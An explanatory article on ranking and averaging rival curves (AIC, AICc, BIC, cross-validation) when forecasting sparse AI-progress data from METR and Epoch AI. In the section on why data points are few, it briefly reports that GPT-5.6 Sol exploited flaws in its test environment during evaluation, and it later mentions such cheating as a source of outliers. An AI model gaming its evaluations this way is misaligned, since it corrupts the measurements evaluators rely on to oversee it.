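# Ranking and averaging rival models when evaluation data are sparse

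## Rival curves and few data points

In statistics, model selection means choosing among several mathematical descriptions of the same data, such as a straight line, a line with a break in it, or an S-curve. Model averaging means keeping several of these candidates and combining their predictions. Forecasters of AI progress need both because the record of what AI systems can do is short. Several curves often fit one or two dozen data points about equally well but diverge within a year or two of the last point.

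Two data sets recur in these forecasts. One comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, and the other from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress.

### What one data point is

METR measures ability by the length of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined an AI system's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that the AI system completes half of the time. (How long the AI system itself works on them does not enter.) They had skilled professionals attempt software tasks lasting from one second to about 30 hours, recorded 2,529 hours of this work, and then ran AI systems on the same tasks, scoring each attempt as a pass or a failure. For each AI system they fitted the curve

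$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length in human time. The curve crosses 50% at $t = h$, so $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer.

In a review of its own modelling choices, METR describes a suite of about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. Each AI system typically attempts each task eight times. METR reduces each system's roughly 1,800 passes and failures to a single $h$, which it plots at the system's release date as one point on the trend chart.

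Such a point is an estimate and can be imprecise. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate also depends on the choice of success curve. When METR replaced the curve above with other reasonable ones, the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. So there are rival curves both for how one AI system's success declines with task length and for how horizons grow from one system to the next. Most of the forecasting dispute is about the growth curves.

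The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that the score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

with $C_m$ the AI system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a slope. They fitted all of these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. One point on the index is one AI system's $C_m$ at its release date, after rescaling.

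The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit, so both have to be set by convention. For example, adding the same constant to every $C$ and every $D$ leaves all predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI's published table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at exactly 150, both without error bars, which suggests that these two AI systems define the scale. A gain of ten points is then half the distance between them and can't be read as an amount of time or money.

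### Why the points are few

The first METR trend used 13 AI systems released over six years. METR's log of updates adds some twenty more by May 2026, though several of them, such as the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, were behind the frontier when they came out. Epoch AI has index values for well over 150 AI systems, but its frontier trends use only those that set a record on release. There were 23 of these as of 1 September 2026. Ten date from before the frontier shifted to reasoning systems, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other 13 are reasoning systems released since September 2024. They arrived about one every seven or eight weeks, a rate that evaluators cannot speed up.

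A single evaluation also takes one to two weeks or more, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the releases without a horizon. Long tasks take the most work because a human has to do them first, and many humans fail. In the two suites with the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues counted 286 successes in 558 human attempts, and for 21 tasks they had to use researchers' guesses about length.

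Data points are also lost to saturation, when AI systems solve nearly everything in a test and it can no longer distinguish between them. By May 2026, METR was marking every horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks. Cheating makes other points unreliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the system exploited flaws in the test environment so often that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those attempts.

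METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Longer tasks should make the newest data points more precise, but they do not add model releases to the data.

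### Four shapes on a log scale

Analysts usually plot the logarithm of the horizon $h$ against time, so a straight line means exponential growth. If $\log h = a + bt$, then $h = e^{a}e^{bt}$, and the horizon doubles every $\ln 2 / b$ units of time. The published comparisons mostly involve variants of four curve shapes.

| Shape | Formula for $\log h(t)$ | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | $a + bt$ | $a, b$ |
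| Accelerating | $a + bt + ct^2$, with $c > 0$ | $a, b, c$ |
| Broken line | $a + bt + d\,\max(0,\, t-\tau)$ | $a, b, d, \tau$ |
| Levelling off | $\log H - \log\big(1 + e^{-r(t-m)}\big)$ | $H, r, m$ |

In the accelerating shape, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A more extreme version, the hyperbola $h = A/(T-t)^k$, reaches infinity at the finite date $T$. The broken line has growth rate $b$ up to the date $\tau$ and $b + d$ afterwards. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's in-house index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which describes a broken line with $\tau$ at October 2025.

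The levelling-off model is an S-curve in $h$ with a ceiling at $H$. Long before the midpoint $m$, it is almost exactly a straight line with slope $r$ on the log scale, so the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. One reason METR gives for not fitting this curve is that small differences in the data points can produce very different ceilings.

The same formulas apply to the Epoch index, with the index itself on the left-hand side because it already behaves roughly like a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fits the relationship between capability on their scale and the log of METR's horizon fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

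### Fitting, likelihood and overfitting

Suppose seven AI systems come out at six-month intervals, and their horizons, counted in doublings above one minute, are 1.0, 2.2, 2.7, 3.9, 4.8, 6.3 and 7.1. The oldest system has a horizon of two minutes, and the newest has a horizon of 137 minutes.

To fit a candidate is to choose the parameter values under which it matches the data best. The usual measure of the match is the likelihood, the probability that the candidate gives to the data actually observed, at given parameter values. (For continuous data it is a probability density.) If the points scatter independently around the curve with a normal distribution of standard deviation $s$, the log of the likelihood for $n$ points is

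$$\log L = -\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{\text{RSS}}{2s^2}$$

where RSS is the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and curve. Making $L$ as large as possible then comes to the same thing as making RSS as small as possible. For the seven points the best straight line has an RSS of 0.267 and the best curve of the form $a + bt + ct^2$ has 0.199. At its best, the bent curve gives the data a likelihood 2.8 times as high.

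The bent curve was bound to fit at least as well as the straight line, because the line is the bent curve with $c$ set to zero. Statisticians say that the line is nested in the curve. Fitting the curve gives a nonzero $c$ only if that improves the fit, so the better fit is not by itself evidence of acceleration. Even if the true trend were perfectly straight, scatter in the data would almost always make the fitted $c$ slightly different from zero.

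A polynomial with seven parameters passes exactly through all seven points, but it predicts that the next AI system, six months later, will have a horizon of 0.13 seconds, down from more than two hours. The polynomial is overfitted because its extra parameters reproduce the scatter in these points, which will be different in new data.

The same thing happens with real data. METR's standard fit gives each AI system its own steepness $\beta$, and a simpler version nested in it uses one shared $\beta$. The standard version must fit the observed attempts at least as well. But when METR left out one task family at a time and predicted it from the rest, the shared $\beta$ predicted best of all the alternatives tried. Ho and colleagues give a related warning about a hard mathematics benchmark whose scores appeared to predict METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. Only about ten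 AI systems had both measurements, and a very high correlation is easy to get with so few points.

### Ranking, weighting and forecasting

People often confuse ranking models with weighting them. Ranking puts the candidates in order by some score. It does not show that any of them is good, since the best of four poor curves still comes first. Weighting gives each candidate a share in a combined forecast, so the size of the gap between scores matters as well as their order. The likelihood ratio of 2.8 above cannot be used directly to set the shares, because part of the bent curve's advantage comes from its third parameter.

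Forecasting extends a candidate curve, or a weighted mixture of candidates, past the last observation. This assumes that the shape will continue to hold, which no score on past data can test. Candidates that are nearly tied in the ranking can also give different forecasts. The line and the bent curve are hard to tell apart over the three years of the constructed data, but two years after the data end, one gives a horizon more than twice the other's.

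### What a confidence interval leaves out

Here are the two forecasts for that date, with the 95% confidence interval for the trend that standard regression formulas give in each case.

| Candidate | RSS | Horizon two years after the last point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.267 | 38 hours | 21 to 67 hours |
| Bent curve | 0.199 | 92 hours | 10 to 820 hours |

The line's narrow interval reflects only parameter uncertainty, which is how uncertain the line's height and slope remain after fitting seven noisy points, assuming the trend is straight. It leaves out structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the trend is straight at all. The bent curve's central forecast of 92 hours lies outside the interval, although the seven points do not rule out either candidate (the estimate of $c$ is 0.029, with a standard error of 0.024).

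A standard identity makes the split exact. If candidate $k$ has weight $w_k$, predicts $m_k$ and has variance $V_k$ around that prediction, the variance of the combined forecast is

$$\sum_k w_k V_k \;+\; \sum_k w_k\,(m_k - \bar m)^2$$

with $\bar m$ the weighted mean of the predictions. The first sum is the uncertainty within the candidates and the second is their disagreement. In the example, measured in squared doublings, the line's own variance is 0.10, while with equal weights the disagreement term is 0.41. An analyst who fits only the line sets the disagreement term to zero, whatever the truth.

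One way around this problem is to fit a candidate model broad enough to include its rivals, so that the choice between structures becomes a matter of estimating a parameter. The bent curve includes the line in this way, and its interval contains the line's whole interval, but the top of that wider interval is about 80 times the bottom. Even that range covers only one kind of smooth bend, and neither candidate can represent a sudden break in the year after the last observation.

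Published intervals on AI trends have the same limitation. Kwa and colleagues fitted one straight line to 2019–2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. They obtained the interval by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. Fitting only the 2024 AI systems gave 104 days, far below that range. The two results are compatible because the interval is for a single line through the whole period, while 104 days would be the doubling time for the later part of a line with a break. The shorter estimate rests on very few AI systems, and Kwa and colleagues found the apparent speed-up difficult to distinguish from noise.

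Epoch AI draws a more careful band, which accounts for errors in the index values and for the scatter of individual AI systems around the trend. Epoch built the band by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index. For 1 January 2027, the trend for reasoning systems is about 170, with a 90% band of 166 to 176. Each refit is a straight line through the systems that set records from September 2024 to June 2026, so the band does not account for a trend that bends or breaks after that.

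## Scoring fit against complexity: AIC, AICc and BIC

To offset the better fit that extra parameters bring by themselves, information criteria add a penalty that depends on the number of fitted parameters, $k$. If $\hat L$ is the highest likelihood a candidate can reach on $n$ data points, the three most common criteria are

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln\hat L + 2k, \qquad \text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln\hat L + k\ln n$$

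The candidate with the lowest score ranks first. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because each score includes constants unrelated to the candidate's quality.

For curves fitted by least squares, $-2\ln\hat L$ equals $n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)$ plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The scatter of the points around the curve is also estimated from the data, so it counts as a parameter. A straight line therefore has $k=3$ parameters, which are the intercept, the slope and the scatter.

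### AIC: how much the fit flatters the candidate

Hirotugu Akaike developed AIC in papers of 1973 and 1974 to estimate how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source. *Multimodel Inference* (Burnham and Anderson, 2004) explains that this amounts to estimating the expected log probability that the fitted model assigns to such data. The log-likelihood on the old data overestimates this quantity because the analyst chose the parameters to fit those data.

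In the simplest case, $n$ points scatter normally around an unknown level $\mu$ with a known standard deviation $s$, and the analyst estimates $\mu$ by the average $\bar y$. On these points, the log-likelihood of $\bar y$ exceeds that of $\mu$ by $n(\bar y-\mu)^2/2s^2$, which averages one half. On $n$ new points, the expected log-likelihood of $\bar y$ is lower than that of $\mu$ by the same quantity, so again by one half on average. The log-likelihood of $\bar y$ on the original points therefore overstates its log-likelihood on new points by 1 on average.

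In large samples, each additional parameter adds about 1 to the gap between a model's log-likelihood on the data used to fit it and its expected log-likelihood on new data. Subtracting the number of parameters, $k$, therefore makes $\ln\hat L - k$ a nearly unbiased estimate of performance on new data. Akaike multiplied this by $-2$ to get AIC, for what Burnham and Anderson call historical reasons. Because the penalty is an estimate of bias, the analyst is not free to adjust it to taste.

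### AICc: the correction for small samples

A correction of about 1 per parameter is too small when $n$ is small. For candidate models that are linear in their coefficients and have normal errors, the exact correction can be derived in a few steps. Let $p$ be the number of coefficients, so that $k=p+1$, and let $\hat\sigma^2=\text{RSS}/n$ be the estimated error variance.

On the old data, the squared errors divided by $\hat\sigma^2$ add up to exactly $n$. On new data at the same dates, the squared errors add up to $(n+p)\sigma^2$ on average, where $\sigma^2$ is the true scatter and the extra $p$ comes from errors in the coefficients. But $\hat\sigma^2$ is usually too small, since the curve has bent towards its own points, and the average of $\sigma^2/\hat\sigma^2$ is $n/(n-p-2)$. The expected total on new data is then $n(n+p)/(n-p-2)$, which exceeds $n$ by

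$$\frac{2kn}{n-k-1} \;=\; 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

This is the whole AICc penalty. The part that AIC lacks is needed because the scatter is estimated from the residuals. A flexible curve leaves small residuals, so it underestimates how widely new points will scatter. If analysts knew the true scatter in advance, plain AIC would be exact for these candidates. They don't know it for AI trends, because published error bars cover only the measurement of each AI system, and the points also scatter because some systems really are ahead of the trend and others behind it.

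Hurvich and Tsai (1989) derived the correction for regression and for time series, and recommended it when the sample is small or $k$ is a moderate to large fraction of $n$. Burnham and Anderson advise using it whenever $n/k$ is below about 40 for the largest candidate. By that rule a curve with five parameters needs 200 data points before plain AIC will do, and no frontier trend in AI has anywhere near that many. (Software documentation from Colorado State University, *AIC, AICc, QAIC, and AICc*, puts the effective sample size in the place of $n$, which makes the correction larger still when points are correlated.)

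### BIC: the probability of the data

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, started instead from the probability of the data under a candidate model before fitting. This is the average of the likelihood over all the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand, rather than its maximum.

Take a candidate with one parameter, and suppose that every value in a range of width $W$ seemed equally likely. With $n$ points the likelihood usually forms a bell-shaped peak of height $\hat L$ and standard deviation $v/\sqrt n$, where $v$ measures how uncertain a single observation would leave the parameter. The area under the peak divided by $W$ gives the average, and $-2$ times its logarithm is

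$$-2\ln\hat L \;+\; \ln n \;+\; 2\ln\frac{W}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,v}$$

With $k$ parameters there are $k$ terms of each kind. BIC keeps $k\ln n$ and drops the last part, which does not grow with $n$. Schwarz proved only that the remainder stays bounded as $n$ grows.

That guarantee is weak with 15 points. $\ln 15$ is 2.7, while the dropped term is close to zero if $W$ is 2.5 times $v$ and 4.6 if $W$ is 25 times $v$. The term BIC drops can therefore be larger than the one it keeps. When a line is compared with a broken line, the dropped terms for the shared parameters are nearly equal and mostly cancel. The remaining difference depends on how large a change in the growth rate seemed plausible before the data came in, which BIC does not take into account.

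Schwarz also noted that his penalty exceeds Akaike's only when there are at least eight observations, because $\ln n$ is below 2 for smaller samples. The constructed example in the introduction has seven points. On those points, AIC is 0.08 lower and BIC 0.13 lower for the bent curve than for the straight line, while AICc is 11.9 lower for the line.

### Twelve points and one break

Suppose an analyst has 12 points and compares a straight line ($k=3$) with a line that has one break ($k=5$, with the date of the break and the change in slope). The break cuts the squared error by a third. The improvement in fit is then the same under every criterion:

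$$12\,\ln\frac{\text{RSS}_\text{line}}{\text{RSS}_\text{break}} = 12\ln 1.5 = 4.87$$

| Criterion | Penalty, line | Penalty, break | Extra penalty | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 6 | 10 | 4 | Break, by 0.9 |
| BIC | 7.45 | 12.42 | 4.97 | Line, by 0.1 |
| AICc | 6 + 3 = 9 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 11 | Line, by 6.1 |

At $n=12$, AICc is stricter than BIC, although textbooks often describe BIC as the strict criterion, which it is in large samples. BIC adds 2.5 per parameter for every candidate. AICc adds 3 per parameter for the line and 4 for the broken line, because its denominator $n-k-1$ shrinks as $k$ approaches $n$. BIC has no such term, since Schwarz let $n$ grow while $k$ stayed fixed. For these two candidates, BIC becomes the stricter criterion at 23 points, which happens to be the number of record-setting AI systems in Epoch AI's frontier data. The next table shows how much a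 break must reduce squared error to score lower than the line.

| Data points | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 34% | 60% |
| 23 | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| 50 | 8% | 14% | 9% |

By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a candidate within 2 points of the best has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. AIC and BIC therefore both give a tie in the example, although they rank the candidates in opposite orders. The break improves the fit by 4.87 points, but AICc still puts it 6.1 points behind because its penalty outweighs that improvement. The penalty is large because a five-parameter curve fitted to 12 observations is very likely to predict badly.

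Ties of this kind are common. In *marp*, Tsou, Huang and Kang (2026) demonstrate their software by fitting six probability distributions to 15 waiting times between events. All six AIC values lie within 1.2 points of one another. The gamma distribution has the lowest AIC, 0.07 below the simpler exponential, but the exponential has the lowest BIC, by 0.6. Reporting only the top-ranked distribution would hide the fact that the winner depends on the criterion.

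### Predicting well and finding the truth

AIC and AICc estimate which candidate will predict best when fitted to the amount of data available. That candidate can change as data accumulate, because a larger sample supports more parameters. BIC's target doesn't depend on sample size. If the list contains the true candidate, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Burnham and Anderson show that if the list doesn't contain it, BIC converges on the simplest of the candidates closest to the truth.

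AIC does not become certain to select the true model as data accumulate. When one parameter is superfluous, AIC still includes it 16% of the time in large samples. For BIC the rate is about 3% at 100 data points and 1% at 1,000. Schwarz concluded that, under his assumptions, AIC could not be optimal in large samples. Burnham and Anderson reply that those assumptions rarely hold. They argue that most real problems involve many effects of gradually declining size, with no simple true model among the candidates, and that BIC then tends to select too few parameters.

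Their description seems more realistic for AI trends. Growth in time horizons depends on computing power, money, algorithms and training data, and nobody expects their combined effect to be exactly a straight line with one bend. Even a true candidate model may not be the best one to use. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), an overview by Ding, Tarokh and Yang, describes a "practically nonparametric" case in which the best predictor depends on the sample size $n$ because the sample is small.

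The "new data" in AICc's derivation are fresh observations at the same dates as the old ones, which weakens its apparent advantage over BIC for forecasting. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, reports that AIC and AICc, unlike BIC, have a large-sample guarantee for forecasts one step ahead. In an AI trend, that covers only the next release. All three criteria led to very similar conclusions on the study's sales series.

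### What makes two scores comparable

The log-likelihood is a sum with one term per data point, so AICs are comparable only between models fitted to the same points. An analyst cannot compare the AIC of a line fitted to all AI systems since 2019 with that of a line fitted only to those since 2024. The proper alternative to the single line is a broken line fitted to the full series. *Appropriate Model Selection*, McLaughlin's handout for a biostatistics course, lists comparing models across data sets or response variables among the mistakes to avoid.

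The second mistake is easy to make with time horizons, because one analyst may measure errors in hours and another in log hours, which gives their squared errors different units. If the first analyst switches from hours to minutes, every raw error grows by a factor of 60, and with 12 points the score rises by $12\ln 3600 = 98$. Errors on the log scale don't change, so the choice of unit could decide which candidate scores better.

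The analyst can correct for this by adding $2\sum\ln h_i$ to the log-scale score before comparing it with a raw-scale score, because if $\ln h$ has a normal distribution, the probability density of $h$ is the density of $\ln h$ divided by $h$. For the waiting times in *marp*, the log-normal distribution has an AIC of 155.6, level with its rivals. If the software had scored it on the logarithms of the data, its AIC would have been 42, and it would have appeared to beat them by more than 113 points.

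Even after the correction, the comparison partly depends on what each candidate assumes about the errors. A candidate with constant scatter in hours assumes the same error for an AI system with a two-minute horizon as for one with a twelve-hour horizon, and it may score worse for that reason alone, regardless of its trend.

The derivations of AIC and AICc impose other conditions. Zhang and Cavanaugh (2016) note that AIC requires maximum likelihood fits and a sample large enough for the usual large-sample results to hold, and that AICc was derived for linear regression with normal errors. If the errors are correlated or have occasional large outliers, the bias is no longer close to $k$. Takeuchi's 1976 criterion, a generalisation of AIC, estimates the bias from the data instead, but Burnham and Anderson warn that it needs quite large samples.

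*Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008) shows that when a candidate has many parameters relative to the data, so that $k/n$ is not close to zero, AIC, AICc and BIC can all be misleading about how it will perform out of sample. In the 12-point example, $k/n$ is 0.42 for the broken line.

A wrong $k$ also distorts the comparison. Some authors, including Ding, Tarokh and Yang, leave the scatter out of their count and adjust the AICc formula to compensate. An analyst who used their count in the formula above would find the line ahead by 3.5 in the example instead of 6.1.

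### Break dates and singularity dates

All three penalties assume that each parameter is regular, which roughly means that the likelihood has a single smooth peak and that a small change in the parameter makes a small, distinct change in the curve. The date $\tau$ of a break is not regular, because if the true trend is straight, the change in slope is zero and $\tau$ has no effect on the curve. The estimate of $\tau$ then has no true date to approach.

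Fitting $\tau$ then means trying every possible date and keeping the one that suits the noise best. The gain in fit is the largest of many chance gains, and counting $\tau$ as one parameter can understate it. Schwarz's proof doesn't cover the case either, as it requires candidates that form linear subspaces, and broken lines with an unknown date do not. (Where the data contain a large and obvious break, $\tau$ behaves much more like an ordinary parameter. But then nobody needs a criterion to see it.)

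In the 12-point example, the broken line leads by 0.87 on AIC, which equals the penalty for 0.43 parameters. If the search over dates should add even half a parameter more than was counted, that lead disappears. Reading the date off the chart and not counting it at all is a much worse error. The broken line then has $k=4$ and scores better on all three criteria, by 2.9 on AIC, 2.4 on BIC and 0.2 on AICc. The same question arises for the October 2025 change of pace in Anthropic's in-house index, because the date counts as a parameter if analysts found it by looking at the data.

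It is safer to simulate many data sets from the fitted straight line, fit a broken line to each, and count how often noise alone cuts the squared error by a third. Another approach is to make the penalty depend on the size of the search. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos, 2025) finds that AIC and BIC are often inadequate for choosing among very large sets of candidates, and proposes a penalty that grows with the number of terms the analyst could have included.

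The finite date $T$ at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is irregular in another way. If $T$ and the exponent increase together, the hyperbola approaches exponential growth, so a straight line on the log scale is the limiting case in which $T$ is infinitely far away. Near that limit the data determine only the ratio of $T$ to the exponent, so the two parameters effectively act as one and a penalty for two can be too high. $T$ must also lie after the last observation, and a parameter estimated at a boundary is not regular.

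Masuda (2026) tests such a comparison in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*. As a system approaches a tipping point, where it jumps to a different state, its fluctuations grow towards infinity. Masuda fits a straight line and a diverging curve to the size of the fluctuations, refits both after every new reading, and raises an alarm only when AICc favours the diverging curve by at least 10 for three readings in a row. In 100 simulated runs of one system, with at most 50 readings each, the alarm always came before the tipping point. The estimated location of the tipping point was much less reliable, and it fell well short of the true location in runs with an early alarm. A large AICc gap can thus be good evidence that a curve is accelerating without revealing much about when it would diverge.

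### How often the better predictor wins

For regular parameters one can calculate how often each criterion makes the right choice. Take 12 points with independent normal errors, and let the rivals be a straight line and the bent curve $a+bt+ct^2$. The bent curve has the smaller expected squared prediction error at the observed dates if the true $c$ is larger than one standard error of its estimate. Otherwise the line does. The t distribution gives these approximate rates:

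| True bend, in standard errors | Better predictor | AIC correct | BIC correct | AICc correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Line | 77% | 82% | 93% |
| 2 | Bent curve | 77% | 72% | 49% |
| 3 | Bent curve | 95% | 94% | 81% |

AICc protects well against false bends but misses half of the moderate real ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common real bends are, which we can't learn from 12 points.

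Richards (2005), in *Testing Ecological Theory Using the Information-Theoretic Approach*, found the same pattern in simulations of bees visiting flowers. He knew the true visiting rates, so he could work out which candidate model predicted best on average and count how often it had the lowest score in 2,000 trials. He compared four candidates in his first study and three in his second.

| Study | Plants | Parameters of the best predictor | AIC correct | AICc correct |
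|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 | 46% | 66% |
| First | 24 | 2 | 48% | 42% |
| First | 40 | 2 | 65% | 62% |
| Second | 10 | 1 | 60% | 63% |
| Second | 20 | 1 | 69% | 70% |

AICc did better than AIC where the simplest adequate candidate was best, and slightly worse where an extra parameter was worthwhile. Richards saw no clear advantage in the correction overall, though his data were counts and yes/no outcomes, for which it was not derived. In the second study, one candidate could match the truth exactly but predicted worse than a simpler one at both sample sizes.

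*A Variant of AIC based on the Bayesian Marginal Likelihood* (2015) compared AIC with BIC, which Richards did not test, in simulated regressions with 50 observations. The candidates included the true model, which had two variables. AIC gave the smaller prediction error when the noise was strong (0.213 against 0.224), and BIC did when it was weaker (0.0220 against 0.0228). Burnham and Anderson found much larger differences with 252 observations and 13 possible predictors. When only one predictor had an effect, selecting by AICc gave 2.5 times the squared prediction error of selecting by BIC. When all 13 had effects, it gave about three quarters of BIC's error. Which criterion predicts better depends on how many small effects there are.

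The scores are also noisy. In Richards's trials, the AIC of the best predictor varied between simulated data sets with a standard deviation of about 3. The gap between rival candidates varies less because their scores partly move together, but a lead of 0.9 is still well within the noise. When Richards kept every candidate within 2 points of the lowest score, the best predictor was among them in 77% to 96% of trials. To keep it in at least 95% of trials in every setting, he had to retain candidates up to 7 points behind. In the 12-point example, that rule would keep both the line and the break under all three criteria.

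## Scoring candidates on held-out data

Information criteria use a formula to estimate how well a candidate would predict new data. In cross-validation, the analyst hides part of the data, fits the candidate to the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden part. The analyst doesn't need to count parameters. If the analyst repeats the search for a break date in every refit, the score already accounts for the overfitting that the search adds. But the analyst has to decide what to hide, and that choice determines which kind of prediction the score measures.

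### Leaving out one point at a time

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst removes one data point, fits the candidate to the others, and records the log of the probability density that the fitted candidate gives to the missing value. After doing this for every point, the analyst adds up the results:

$$\widehat{\text{elpd}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i}), \qquad p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y_{-i})\,d\theta$$

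Here $y_{-i}$ is all the data except point $i$. In this Bayesian version, the prediction averages over all values of the parameters $\theta$, weighting each by its probability given the remaining data. The sum estimates the expected log predictive density (elpd), the expected log probability that the fitted candidate gives to a new data set of the same size, so a higher sum is better.

To compare two candidates, the analyst subtracts their scores point by point, which gives $n$ differences $d_i$. The total of these differences is the estimated lead of the first candidate. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, give the usual standard error of this total as

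$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Comparing two models on the same held-out points works like a paired test. A point that is hard to predict lowers both models' scores, and most of that effect cancels in the difference between them.

Here are the scores for the seven AI systems constructed in the introduction, with flat priors on the coefficients and on the log of the scatter. (The differences come from unrounded scores.)

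| AI system left out | Straight line | Bent curve | Line minus bent curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −0.54 | −0.62 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.75 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.04 | −0.78 | 0.82 |
| Total | −1.76 | −2.86 | 1.09 |

The line leads by 1.09 with a standard error of 1.08, so the order could easily be due to chance. The whole lead comes from the first and last systems, which favour the line by 1.39 in total, while the five in the middle favour the bent curve by 0.30. When the last system is held out, both candidates extrapolate by six months, and the bent curve misses by 0.45 doublings and the line by 0.07.

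AICc gave the line a much larger lead on the same data. The gap of 11.9 is on a scale of minus two times the log-likelihood, so it corresponds to about 6 in the units used here. AICc uses only each candidate's single best fit and treats the estimated scatter as exact, which heavily penalizes a flexible curve fitted to seven points. The Bayesian predictions allow for uncertainty about the scatter, so they are wider and a miss lowers the score less.

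With a dozen points, refitting a candidate a dozen times takes seconds. When the data are thousands of individual attempts and the Bayesian fit is slow, analysts use a shortcut called Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS-LOO). They fit the candidate once to all the data and draw many parameter values from the fitted distribution. To imitate a fit without point $i$, they give more weight to the draws under which point $i$ was improbable. As *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* explains, the raw weights can be unstable because the full-data distribution is usually narrower than the one without the point. A few draws may then have nearly all the weight. Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted curve, and a diagnostic called $\hat k$ shows where this isn't enough. Values above 0.7 mark points whose removal changes the prediction a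 great deal. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) warns that the shortcut can badly understate accuracy when each group has its own parameter and only one data point. A trend model has this structure if each AI system has its own ability parameter and only one measured horizon.

### When the standard error misleads

Sivula and colleagues tested the standard error by simulation. They generated 2,000 data sets at each of several sizes from 16 to 1,024 points and fitted two nested regressions to each. The larger regression had one extra variable, whose true effect they varied. Because they knew how the data were generated, they could use 4,000 further data sets to find out which fit actually predicted better and by how much.

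The standard error was unreliable when the two candidates made similar predictions. If the extra variable had no effect, the estimated lead and the true lead were negatively correlated. This happens because chance patterns in some data sets suggest an effect, and the larger regression then predicts the held-out points well. But its fitted effect is furthest from the true value of zero in those data sets, so it does worst on new data. In a simple case with known noise, Sivula and colleagues proved that the errors in the estimated lead stay strongly skewed however large the data set becomes.

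The standard error was also usually too small when data sets were small. Sivula and colleagues suggest particular caution below about 100 observations, with a higher threshold if the candidates differ only slightly. With 128 observations and a moderate true effect, the standard error worked well. The third problem was outliers that neither candidate model fit well. Shifting one observation by 20 standard deviations biased the estimated lead, sometimes enough to reverse its sign. In an AI trend, a horizon that depends heavily on how the evaluators counted cheating could have a similar effect.

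Part of the reason is that the differences $d_i$ are not independent, because each point helps to fit the candidates that predict the others. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance is unbiased in general. The formula also does not account for how much the true lead varies between data sets. Resampling the differences in a Bayesian bootstrap brought no practical benefit in these experiments. The pattern was similar with count data, flexible curves and ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the data at a time.

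Sivula and colleagues advise analysts to check each candidate against the data before comparing them, and to average the candidates if none is clearly best. Aki Vehtari, a statistician at Aalto University and one of Sivula's co-authors, offered some rules of thumb in a blog post as his personal opinion. He would trust the standard error of a lead if the candidates fit reasonably well, there are more than about 100 observations and the lead is larger than 4. When the lead is smaller, the standard error is a poor guide, but choosing the wrong candidate makes little difference to predictive performance. Other researchers have since turned this advice into a test. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* treats a lead as meaningful only if it exceeds both 4 and twice its standard error.

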